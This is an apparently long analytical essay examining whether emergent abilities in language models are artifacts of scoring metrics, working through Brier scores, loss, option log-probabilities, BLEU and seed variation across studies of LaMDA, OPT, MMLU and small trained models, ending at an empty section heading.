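The average grade on a test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size, which could happen if one bias affects them all. Suppose a model must label sentences about sports as plausible or implausible, as in the sports understanding task, and half of them are plausible. A small model can't distinguish them and gives "plausible" a probability of 0.70 every time. Larger models have the same bias but also favor the correct label, more strongly as model size increases.

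| Boost | Correct label, plausible sentences | Correct label, implausible sentences | Average | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 100% | 0.25 |

The model has the same bias toward answering "plausible" on every implausible sentence, so its multiple-choice grade stays at chance while it learns a good deal about sport, and then doubles once it has learned enough to overcome that bias.

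A model that gave both labels a probability of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.50. The second and third models in this imaginary family do much better than that, so their probabilities show skill even though their grades are still at chance. The same pattern in real models would support the scoring explanation.

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a less realistic sketch based on their scaling formula, in which small models give the correct token a probability close to zero. A small model in the sketch would therefore almost always choose the wrong one of two options, whereas real small models are right about half the time on these tests.

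### The LaMDA results

The public could not query LaMDA, but BIG-Bench had published its models' outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues identified tasks on which LaMDA seemed to show emergent abilities under multiple-choice grade, then re-scored the same tasks with the Brier score, one of BIG-Bench's metrics. They report that the emergent abilities disappeared.

The Brier score plots cover four tasks. Later critics name only one of them, Swahili–English proverbs. The other three are probably sports understanding, irony identification and logical arguments, because Wei lists eight BIG-Bench tasks as emerging at LaMDA 137B, and only these three and the proverbs task offer fixed options. The remaining four, such as word sorting, require the model to write an answer.

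Wei reports that under the original grade, LaMDA scores near chance on all four tasks at every size except the largest, where it is clearly above chance. Berti and colleagues disagree about the proverbs task. They count only three tasks where changing the metric removed an emergent ability, and add in a footnote that the proverbs task "was not emergent also with the first metric". If they are right, there was no jump on that task for the Brier score to remove.

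Three tasks, tested on one model family, are a small sample of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list. If the logical arguments task is one of the three, the evidence is even weaker, because that task has only 32 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the change in Brier score with model size as smooth on all four tasks. Their critics accept that the score falls as models get larger, but dispute that this means the models were getting better at the tasks.

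### What a guesser scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a Brier score can improve greatly without any gain in skill. They compare two models on four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D. One model always gives A a probability of 1, while the other always gives each option 0.25. Neither has learned anything about the questions, and both have an expected accuracy of 25%.

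The first model scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. The second scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. A model family that moved from the first pattern to the second would halve its Brier score just by becoming less sure of its guesses.

The same holds for any number of options. If a model gives option j the probability qⱼ on every question, whatever the question is, its expected score is

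(1 − 1/C) + Σⱼ (qⱼ − 1/C)²

where C is the number of options. The first part is the score for uniform guessing. The second is a penalty for favouring some options over others, and a model can eliminate it without knowing a single answer.

This follows because the Brier score is strictly proper, as Schaeffer and colleagues note when they introduce it. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true probabilities. If a model has no information about which option is correct, its best forecast is 0.25 for each. Moving towards that makes the model a better forecaster, so the metric should reward it, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to match proverbs.

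Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the floor on four-option questions and disregard any improvement while the score is still above it. This seems right when the score is used to measure ability, but improvement above the floor still has some relevance. In the sports example, the lean towards "plausible" delayed the jump in the grade, so a model that lost this lean would need less knowledge to start getting implausible sentences right. A falling Brier score could be a sign that the jump is getting closer, even if the model has learned nothing about sport yet.

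### Were the LaMDA scores divided?

To apply this test to LaMDA, we need to know how Schaeffer and colleagues calculated their scores, because conventions differ. *sklearn.metrics.brier score loss*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives the same four predictions a score of 0.0375 or 0.075, depending on whether the user halves the sum. Schaeffer and colleagues give only the two-outcome version, which counts just the correct option's term.

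Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA plots show the sum divided by the number of options, because the smallest model scores about 0.25 on the proverbs task, which they consider too low for the full sum. They say that two of the tasks have two options, one has four and one has five. The table gives the score for uniform guessing under three possible conventions.

| Options | Full sum | Sum divided by options | Correct option's term only |
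|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

A short calculation supports their suspicion. Whenever a model ranks a wrong option first, the full sum for that question is at least 0.5, with the lowest values coming from near ties at 0.5 each. A model with an average of 0.25 must therefore get at least half the questions right, which is far above chance with four or five options and very unlikely for the smallest LaMDA. If the plots used only the correct option's term, that model would have to give the correct proverb an average probability of at least 50%, which is hardly more plausible. Dividing the full sum by the number of options fits much better. If the proverbs task is the one with four options, a divided score of 0.25 means a full sum of 1.0, somewhat worse than uniform guessing. A model that knew nothing and always split its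 probability evenly between the same two options would average exactly 1.0.

With division, Du and colleagues find that only the largest LaMDA model beats uniform guessing on the four tasks. They argue that this supports emergent abilities, since the smaller models show no skill even on a continuous metric.

The first half of that argument is strong, because if the smaller models were all at or above the guessing line, their falling Brier scores aren't evidence that they were getting better at sport or proverbs. The plots don't contain the pattern from the sports example, where the Brier score is better than guessing while the grade is still at chance.

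Beating the guessing level doesn't show that performance changed suddenly, because a score that improves in a straight line also crosses that level somewhere. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, score 0.33, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.24 on a two-option task, where lower is better and uniform guessing gets 0.25 after division. Only the largest model beats guessing, but each step is the same improvement of 0.03. To show a sudden change, Du and colleagues would need a last step much larger than the trend predicts, and they don't compare the steps.

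So the LaMDA plots support less than either side claims. They show that the probabilities changed at model sizes where the grade did not, but they don't show whether this change was related to knowing the answers.

### Three models followed through training

Du and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which avoids several of these problems. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokens and the same basic design. The two smaller models were trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gave around 70 checkpoints for each smaller model and almost 60 for the largest, far more points than any plot of finished LaMDA models has.

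They tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets and plotted each score against the training loss instead of the model size. On most tasks, the three models fell on a single curve, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss. When they plotted the scores against training computation, the three models mostly fell on separate curves.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. (A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token.)

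MMLU and C-Eval are four-option multiple-choice tests, so Du and colleagues could check whether the grading method had obscured earlier progress. They scored the checkpoints in three ways.

| Metric | Continuous? | Above a loss of about 2.2 | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | At guessing level | Rises |
| Probability of the correct option | Yes | At guessing level | Rises |
| Brier score | Yes | Falls, but no better than 0.75 | Falls below 0.75 |

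The probability of the correct option is the most informative of the three. It has no threshold, and unjustified confidence can't affect its average when the correct answers are spread evenly, as Du and colleagues found they were on both tests. A model that always puts all its probability on A averages 0.25, the same as one that gives each option 0.25. In the sports example, this measure rose from 0.50 to 0.69 before the grade changed. Du and colleagues saw no such early rise on MMLU and C-Eval.

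This is good evidence that the grading threshold didn't create the flat stretch on these two tests. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, at least for MMLU, because a guesser's accuracy on its 14,042 questions would vary by only about 0.4 points. But Du and colleagues read the turning point off the plots and report no statistical test for it, so a very slow rise before the loss falls to 2.2 remains possible.

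Du and colleagues considered why some tasks have a flat stretch and others don't. They think difficulty is a more likely reason than unfamiliarity with multiple-choice exams. RACE, a reading test with a similar format and solved examples in the prompt, improved from the start. It supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU and C-Eval require knowledge from many school and professional subjects. They didn't test this explanation, for example by splitting MMLU into easier and harder questions.

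The case for a shared threshold is weaker for the two sets of maths problems. Du and colleagues scored these only by exact match, so their results don't show whether the models started learning late or their errors compounded. Scores on GSM8K may also have been rising slowly before the loss reached 2.2. The rank correlation they report between loss and score, which is −1 if every fall in loss brings a higher score, is −0.975 on GSM8K, about as strong as on the tasks that improved steadily. It is weaker on MMLU (−0.80) and C-Eval (−0.83), as one would expect if many checkpoints were guessing.

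### A bend rather than a leap

Berti and colleagues say the experiment showed that performance jumps persisted under smoother metrics, and they take this as evidence that emergent abilities are more than an artifact of evaluation. "Jumps" is too strong a word for these curves. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below the threshold. In their formula for an emergent ability, performance above guessing is zero while the loss L is higher than a threshold η. Once L is lower than η, performance follows some function f(L), which rises as the loss falls. Since f can start from zero, the curve can bend at the threshold without jumping.

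A bend matters more for the claim that abilities are unpredictable than for the claim that they appear all at once. A researcher who had only checkpoints with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no progress on MMLU in any of the three metrics, so switching to a continuous score would not have helped. Once one model has crossed the threshold, prediction becomes much easier, because other models trained on the same data should start to improve at about the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest using this to estimate how much computation a given score would require.

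### Loss and model size

The experiment supports the idea of a threshold but undermines the claim that it occurs at a particular model size. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing smaller models with larger ones. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher training loss and present at lower loss, which a small model can reach by training on more text. They cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which outperformed GPT-3 175B on MMLU with less computation because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

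Their definition can still account for thresholds in size. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the floor below which the loss can't fall, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The loss drops below η when the number of parameters N exceeds

N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Smaller models in the family stay at chance and larger ones rise above it, as Wei and colleagues described. With more training text, loss would be lower at every model size, and performance would rise above chance at a smaller size.

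The formula also shows why a threshold in size would be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose α is 0.3. If η is 0.5 above the floor, models start to improve at about 10 times N₀. If it is 0.4 above the floor, they start at about 21 times N₀. A small error in the estimated loss threshold can therefore double the predicted size.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained like these. Loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different corpora. This means we can't use LaMDA's loss to check whether its largest model had passed 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public text and correcting for vocabulary size, but they don't do this.

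Du and colleagues did not find the threshold in anyone else's models. They confirmed that loss predicts performance in two open families, LLaMA and Pythia, but only on other tasks. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released intermediate checkpoints or performance curves for those tests. Du and colleagues' own 28 smaller training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four late-starting tasks. That is consistent with a threshold, but only the three large runs crossed it.

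### How far this reaches BIG-Bench

MMLU is not part of BIG-Bench, but 51 of the 137 abilities on Wei's list are MMLU topics. The experiment is therefore relevant to a large part of that list, but only indirectly relevant to the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored.

Du and colleagues ran their three models on three BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had called emergent. They left out a fourth, figure-of-speech detection, because its test set was too small and its scores too noisy. On all three tasks, they report a clear turning point in performance as the loss fell. But they show only one performance curve for each task and give no continuous scores, so these results can't rule out that the metric created the turning point.

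A fairly simple, direct test would be to plot the average probability that LaMDA gave the correct option at each model size, using its published outputs for the disputed tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues chose. If that probability rose steadily through the sizes at which the grade was flat, the smaller models were making progress that the grade didn't show. If it stayed at the guessing level until the largest model, the Brier scores fell because models became less confident in their guesses. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Du and colleagues report this comparison.

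## Log-likelihood and partial-credit scores, and the tasks that stayed sharp

In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already published a similar comparison of LaMDA's probabilities in an appendix to the paper that started the debate. They measured the cross-entropy loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA and, for the multiple-choice tasks, plotted the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options. Elsewhere in the appendix, they re-scored written answers with metrics that give partial credit. The losses improved at model sizes where the usual scores were flat, but the partial-credit scores still jumped.

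### The loss on six LaMDA tasks

Three of the six tasks require a written answer: modified arithmetic, IPA transliteration and word unscrambling. The other three, including the 32-question logical arguments task, are multiple choice.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the loss improved where the usual scores were flat, up to about 27 billion parameters. They reasoned that an improvement would mean the small models were getting better in a way that the usual metric missed, and that otherwise the models really weren't getting better at the task. The loss improved on all six tasks. The BIG-Bench team had found the same pattern, and Wei later cited their result as evidence that the log-probability of correct answers improves smoothly with scale.

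The loss can improve so early because it depends on ratios of probabilities. Raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand improves its log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as raising it from one in a thousand to certainty. But the first increase adds only 0.1 percentage points to the expected exact-match score, while the second adds 99.9.

For the written tasks, the researchers plotted error rates under both greedy decoding and random sampling, and the small models failed nearly every time with either method. Greedy decoding therefore can't be the cause of the flat stretch, and the small models gave complete correct answers very little probability.

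Wei and colleagues still call the six tasks emergent, and they say the loss offers no straightforward way to predict when the usual scores will jump. They add that if an answer is right only when every step is right, compounding can explain a jump in the final score, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on each step rises above chance when it does.

### An elbow in the loss

Wei and colleagues report an "elbow" in the loss on the three written tasks, at the model size where the error rate began to drop. The loss was already improving among smaller models, and it improved faster from that point.

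A continuous score can still bend like this. The table compares two imaginary model families on four-token answers, with each model ten times the size of the one before. The loss per token falls steadily in one family and bends sharply at one point in the other.

| Model | Steady loss | Exact match | Loss with elbow | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 2.0 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.2% | 1.9 | 0.05% |
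| 3 | 1.10 | 1.2% | 1.8 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 7.4% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 45% | 0.2 | 45% |

Both families seem to jump at the end on exact match, though their losses show earlier progress. For the steady family, a straight line through the first three models' losses correctly predicts the fifth model's 45% exact match. For the family with the elbow, the same method predicts a loss of 1.6 and an exact-match score of 0.17%, so it misses the jump.

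Schaeffer and colleagues describe the underlying improvement as smooth, continuous and predictable. An elbow can be continuous, but it isn't predictable, at least by extrapolating from the small models. It also conflicts with the single power law they use as an illustration. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, a power-law loss falls fastest among the smallest models and then levels off, which is the opposite of an elbow. GPT-3's exact-match scores on three-digit addition implied a similar elbow.

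One possible reason for the elbow is that the early and late improvements are different kinds of learning. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten of which are the digits. If it gives every token the same probability, its loss is about 10.8 per token. Once it learns that the answer to a sum consists of digits, it can reduce the loss to 2.3 without any ability to add, by giving each digit a probability of one in ten. Going below 2.3 requires some information about the digits, such as which first digits are common, and getting close to zero requires adding. A model family that learned the format gradually and addition later would show steady early gains followed by a bend.

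If this is what happened, the early fall in the loss doesn't show that small models were gradually learning to add. The same problem affects the edit-distance results for GPT-3, where a model could improve its score just by writing answers of the right length. Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by comparing the loss on each digit with the loss of a baseline that uses only how often each digit appears in that position, but Wei and colleagues don't do this.

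The amount of text Google used to train LaMDA may also have contributed. The models from 1.1 to 29 billion parameters each trained on between 132 and 142 billion tokens, but the 69-billion model trained on 292 billion and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. If scores are plotted against parameter count, some of the late improvement would therefore be due to the extra text. Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training computation, which accounts for the computation spent on that text. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in size and in how much data they saw.

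The elbow is also based on few data points. LaMDA first scores clearly above zero at its second-largest size on modified arithmetic, and only at its largest on word unscrambling, so the steep part of the word unscrambling curve may span only two models. The paper describes the elbows without fitting a curve or giving a margin of error.

In a later, more controlled experiment, loss changed abruptly with model size. Gu and colleagues, in a 2025 study described by Berti and colleagues, trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts the models learned. They found abrupt transitions at certain model sizes and at certain proportions of biographies, and the transitions remained when they used validation loss, a continuous measure. This doesn't show that LaMDA's elbows have the same cause, but it weakens the assumption that loss on a particular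 task must fall along a simple curve.

### When correct and wrong options separate

On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss also improved while accuracy was near chance. For these tasks, Wei and colleagues also examined the average log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options. As the models grew, the losses on both fell together until a certain size, where they diverged and accuracy rose substantially.

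It seems impossible for both to improve, since the probabilities of the options add up to 1. The explanation in the appendix is that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. A probability close to zero has a very large negative logarithm, so an average improves a great deal when a model stops being certain and wrong. (The text says that both log-probabilities "decrease", but a falling loss means that they rise towards zero, and only that fits the explanation.)

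For example, on two-option questions, a small model might assign a probability of 0.99 to one option and a medium model might assign 0.80, with that option picked at random in both cases. A large model might also assign 0.80 to one option, but that option is correct on 80% of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average log-probability, correct | Average log-probability, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
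| Small | 50% | −2.31 | −2.31 |
| Medium | 50% | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Large | 80% | −0.50 | −1.33 |

The loss on the correct option falls by 1.39 between the small and medium models, although neither has learned anything about the questions. It falls by only 0.42 between the medium and large models, although the large model has learned the answers. The gap between the columns is a better sign of this learning, and it is zero for both the small and medium models.

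This weakens the conclusion that the small LaMDA models were getting better at the multiple-choice tasks. A lower loss shows that their probabilities were improving as forecasts, but the researchers themselves attribute this to the models becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues made the same criticism of the falling Brier scores on LaMDA. Giving every option an equal probability produces a loss of 0.69 with two options and 1.39 with four, just as it produces a Brier score of 0.75 with four. A model with a higher loss is doing worse than uniform guessing.

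The plots of the options are better evidence on whether the grade hid earlier progress. If small models had been learning the answers while a threshold kept their accuracy flat, the average log-probability of the correct options should have risen above that of the incorrect ones before accuracy rose. Wei and colleagues instead describe the two averages as separating at the same scale as the rise in accuracy. This is evidence against the threshold explanation for these tasks, but it isn't strong, because they judged the timing by eye, the logical arguments task has only 32 questions, and a few very confident mistakes can hide a small gap between two average log-probabilities. Averages of the plain probabilities would be less sensitive to such mistakes.

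### The same pattern in the OPT models

Xia and colleagues studied the options in much more detail on OPT, using 147 checkpoints from six model sizes. They gave each model two solved examples before each question and took the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as its answer. They then plotted the perplexity of the correct and wrong options against validation perplexity, the model's perplexity on held-out text of the kind it trained on.

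They made separate plots for 12 tasks with gradual gains and six with breakthroughs. They chose these tasks by calculating linearity and breakthroughness, then checking the curves by eye. The table sorts the tasks by the labels Wei and colleagues assigned by hand, based on other model families.

| Pattern on OPT | Labelled emergent | Labelled smoothly increasing | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Code line description, phrase relatedness, Swahili–English proverbs | Human organs senses, implicatures | What is the Tao |
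| Gradual | Figure-of-speech detection, misconceptions, strange stories | Date understanding, implicit relations, intent recognition, nonsense words grammar, similarities abstraction, simple ethical questions, undo permutation | HHH alignment, fantasy reasoning |

Six of the 18 tasks have the emergent label, but only three of them broke through on OPT. Two tasks with the smooth label also broke through. The scoring rule can't explain why the labels and the OPT results disagree, since all 18 tasks are multiple choice. A threshold in each question makes a jump possible, but whether one occurs on a particular task seems to depend on the models as well. Small test sets may also explain some of the disagreement. The 2022 annotators had set aside "What is the Tao", for instance, because it had too few examples.

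For the 30-billion and 175-billion parameter models, the gap between the correct and wrong options on the six breakthrough tasks began to widen once validation perplexity fell below about 8, which is also where accuracy began to rise sharply. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of about 2.08, close to the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. The two groups used different training text and tokens, so this may be a coincidence.

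Across all 74 multiple-choice tasks that Xia and colleagues tested, larger models gave lower perplexities to both correct and wrong options. Unlike the LaMDA log-probabilities, these perplexities are not shares of a fixed total, so both can fall simply because the model gets better at predicting text. Larger models even gave lower perplexities to text made entirely of random tokens. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at picking up the distribution of whatever text they have just read, even when it is noise.

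A wrong answer such as "05/11/2021" is still a well-formed date, and a model that has learned the date format will assign it a higher probability than before. Its accuracy improves only if the correct date's probability rises more. Xia and colleagues conclude that the gap between the options drives the gains in accuracy. That is almost true by definition, because the model's answer is whichever option has the highest adjusted probability. The useful finding is that, on the breakthrough tasks, a continuous measure of the options showed no clear separation before accuracy rose.

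However, the gradual tasks show that this measure can miss progress. On these tasks, the all-or-nothing accuracy score increased steadily, but the average perplexities of the correct and wrong options separated only at the end of the curve. Perplexity has no upper limit, so a few very unlikely options could dominate the average and hide small gains on many questions. This might also explain the late separation on the breakthrough tasks, and plotting each question separately would help to rule that out.

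Xia and colleagues see their work as support for the view that the jumps come from coarse measurement, because accuracy on the breakthrough tasks grew continuously during training. Their data support this explanation for the gaps between finished models. They are weaker evidence that accuracy hides a long period of earlier learning, since the answer options on those tasks also began to separate late.

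### Scoring by word overlap

The partial-credit test in the 2022 appendix seems to contradict the scoring explanation most directly. Wei and colleagues scored three emergent tasks with written answers using every metric BIG-Bench provided. These included the word-overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how well an output matches a reference. Scores on all three tasks jumped under every metric, and they concluded that exact match could not be the full explanation for emergence on written tasks.

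Berti and colleagues name four tasks on which partial-credit scores jumped: modified arithmetic, a periodic table task, IPA transliteration and French–English translation. Jacob Steinhardt found the translation result separately, on a standard translation test outside BIG-Bench, scored with BLEU. The remaining three tasks match the number in the appendix. Unlike the other two, the periodic table task is hand-labelled "smoothly increasing".

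Wei and colleagues left out two other emergent tasks, word unscrambling and repeat copy logic, because they considered exact match the only sensible metric for them. Both test whether a model can manipulate the words in its input, so credit for shared words would be misleading. For example, a model that writes a word twice when told to write it three times has failed the task, even though its output shares words with the target. The answer to an unscrambling problem is a single word, so BLEU and ROUGE can't give partial credit for getting some of the words right.

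Word unscrambling could be scored by individual letters, but a model that only copies its input would also earn partial credit. If the target is "bread" and the scrambled word is "beard", the copy is only two edits away from the target. A researcher would have to compare each output's score with the score for copying, which would be better than leaving the task out.

The objection to unscrambling applies to modified arithmetic too. The answer to a three-digit sum is a single number, and metrics that compare words normally treat a number as one word. If the correct answer is 912 and a model writes 902, it has no words in common with the target and scores zero, just as it would for writing 7. BLEU and ROUGE therefore give the same all-or-nothing result as exact match, so the jump unsurprisingly remained. The periodic table task has the same problem when the answer is an element's name, which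 is usually a single word. BLEURT can give intermediate scores, but there is no reason to expect them to rise steadily with the number of correct digits.

IPA transliteration is a better test because its answers contain several words. Its original metric was already BLEU, which gives partial credit, so it was never a case of exact match creating a jump. But BLEU isn't linear either. It takes the share of single words in the output that match the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares with a geometric mean. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n words is right with probability pⁿ, so

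BLEU ≈ (p × p² × p³ × p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5

This ignores accidental matches and BLEU's penalty for outputs that are too short. For a ten-word answer, the metrics would give roughly these scores.

| Probability that a word is right | ROUGE-L, one reference | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

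An increase in p from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 13 points to BLEU, and an increase from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 36. BLEU still distorts the results much less than exact match does. It can make a late rise look steeper, but the score can't stay near zero while a model goes from getting few words right to getting most of them right. For BLEU to rise from 1% to 40%, p has to rise from about 0.16 to 0.69.

BLEU scores can be much lower when software scores each short answer separately. If an output contains no correct run of four words, the geometric mean is zero unless the software adds a correction. This happens about 91% of the time for a five-word answer in which each word independently has a 50% chance of being right. Pooling the counts over all the answers first, which is also common, avoids the problem and gives a score closer to p^2.5, where p is the chance that each word is right.

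Schaeffer and colleagues did not simulate BLEU, but they attribute the steepness of ROUGE-L-Sum in their simulations to how it combines several reference answers. Suppose a five-word output shares its first two words with one reference and its first, third and fifth words with another. ROUGE-L-Sum combines the matches and gives credit for four words. Schaeffer and colleagues say this disproportionately benefits models that make few errors.

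That explanation is doubtful. If each word had an independent chance p of matching each of four references, it would match at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This is 0.76 at p = 0.3 and 0.94 at p = 0.5, so combining references would help weak models most. The explanation also can't account for a jump on a task with a single reference, where the score should be close to linear in the number of correct words, as in the table. The simulation is still a reason not to treat ROUGE-L-Sum as a linear metric in general.

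A metric that is linear in words may not be linear in the units a model writes. If a five-letter word counts only when every letter is right, a model that gets each letter right 60% of the time gets 8% of words right. At 80% it gets 33%, and at 90% it gets 59%. Transliteration depends on getting the letters of each word right, and BLEU and ROUGE don't give partial credit within words, so letter errors compound in the same way.

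The test therefore doesn't show that the three abilities appear suddenly "regardless of the evaluation metric used", as Berti and colleagues suggest some may. The appendix contains a counterexample, since the loss on both modified arithmetic and IPA transliteration improved among models whose usual scores were flat. But the test shows that replacing exact match with a partial-credit metric doesn't always make a jump disappear. IPA transliteration is the strongest case of the three, because it jumps under metrics that can give credit for part of an answer and its loss also has an elbow. Edit distance in letters would be a fairer test, and it would need no new model runs because BIG-Bench has published LaMDA's outputs.

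### Outcomes by task

The table lists these results alongside the edit-distance scores for GPT-3 and the Brier scores for LaMDA. The two LaMDA analyses, of loss and Brier score, cover at most ten of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list. Neither used answers from PaLM, the model family that first showed emergence on most of those tasks.

| Task | Original metric | Re-scored with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
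| 2-digit multiplication and 4-digit addition, GPT-3 | Exact match | Token edit distance | Flattened, with some bends |
| Modified arithmetic | Exact match | Cross-entropy loss | Elbow |
| Modified arithmetic | Exact match | BLEU, ROUGE, BLEURT | Stayed sharp, but word overlap gives no credit for digits |
| IPA transliteration | BLEU | Cross-entropy loss | Elbow |
| IPA transliteration | BLEU | ROUGE, BLEURT | Stayed sharp |
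| Word unscrambling | Exact match | Cross-entropy loss | Elbow; untested with partial credit |
| Periodic table task | BIG-Bench's normalised score | BLEU, ROUGE, BLEURT | Stayed sharp, according to Berti and colleagues |
| Logical arguments and two other multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss, option log-probabilities | Loss improved while accuracy was near chance; options separated when accuracy rose |
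| Swahili–English proverbs and three other multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score | Flattened, but possibly no better than guessing below the largest size |
| Six breakthrough tasks, OPT | Accuracy | Option perplexities | Options separated when accuracy rose |
| Repeat copy logic | Exact match | None | Untested |
| Most other emergent BIG-Bench tasks, including nearly all that first emerged with PaLM | Mostly multiple-choice grade or exact match | None | Untested |

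## Whether jumps survive when many more models are trained or compared

Re-scoring changes the metric, but the plot still shows the same few models. Each point in the 2022 curves normally comes from a single training run, because repeating a run of that size costs too much. A second run on the same text with the same settings would produce a different model, since software randomly picks the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The number that fixes these choices is called the random seed.

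Suppose a run either fails at a task and scores 5%, or learns it and scores 90%. At five successive model sizes, the chance of learning it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs would rise by 17 points at every step, but a developer who trains one model per size would not see that steady rise. In 57% of cases, the five scores would have a single upward jump, which could come at any of four places. In 41% of cases they would fall at least once, and in the other 2% they would stay flat.

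### Hundreds of runs per size

Zhao and colleagues could train many models because the models were tiny. At each size, they trained 250 on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the random seed. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and lists every whole number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the sum backwards, starting with the units, and gets hints that show which digits line up.

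The models trained on counts of up to 30 numbers and were tested on 60. For addition, they trained on sums of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. A model could pass only if it had learned a procedure that also works on longer problems. Each addition score comes from 64,000 problems, so having too few test problems can't explain the results.

At the smallest sizes, every addition run failed. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with low exact-match scores and one with high. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score rose more gradually. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the answers right also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs.

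However, highly successful addition runs appeared abruptly, when the models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common outcome only at a larger size, so a developer who trained one model just above the minimum could easily see it fail and wrongly conclude that it was too small.

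On the counting task, widening the models sometimes lowered the average score because fewer runs succeeded, even though the runs that scored above 50% kept improving with width. When each model size is trained only once, a drop in the curve could likewise be bad luck rather than a sign that larger models are worse at the task.

### One set of runs, two kinds of curve

Zhao and colleagues also plotted an ordinary scaling curve for each seed and calculated its breakthroughness and linearity. On the counting task, seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity. Seed 93's curve looks like a textbook emergent ability and seed 205's looks like steady progress, although the models had the same training data and settings.

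In an imaginary example with six model sizes, failed runs score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6%, and successful runs score 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95%. Picking one run at each size could give any of these curves.

| Runs picked | Scores (%) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successes | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80, 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Four failures, then successes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 80, 95 | 94 | 2.7 |
| Failures at the first and third sizes | 1, 35, 3, 65, 80, 95 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

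The first curve stays within a cluster that improves slowly, and the second switches clusters once. The third switches back and forth, which makes both scores low.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed number produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes, so each point on the curve for seed 93 is a separate random draw. Seeds 93 and 205 are also the two extremes among 250 seeds, so their curves show that both shapes can occur but not how often.

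### Whether exact match creates the clusters

Exact match could separate runs into clusters by itself. If errors are independent, per-digit accuracies of 90%, 98% and 99.9% give exact-match scores of 1.5%, 45% and 96% on 40-digit answers. Runs less than ten points apart in per-digit accuracy could then look like complete failures and near-perfect successes.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each correct answer and averaged these losses over the test. Although this score has no threshold, the addition runs still formed clusters. The failed counting runs spread out more but still produced a visible bump in the plot.

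The worst-token loss is continuous, but it penalizes a single error almost as heavily as exact match does. A model that is nearly certain of 39 correct digits and badly wrong about the fortieth gets a poor score. Zhao and colleagues chose this loss because errors are rare, so averaging over all the tokens would hide the failures. Token edit distance gives credit for the 39 correct digits, so failed and successful runs might be much closer together under that metric. The experiment shows that clusters don't require a threshold, but it doesn't test how they would change under a linear metric.

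### Partly reset language models

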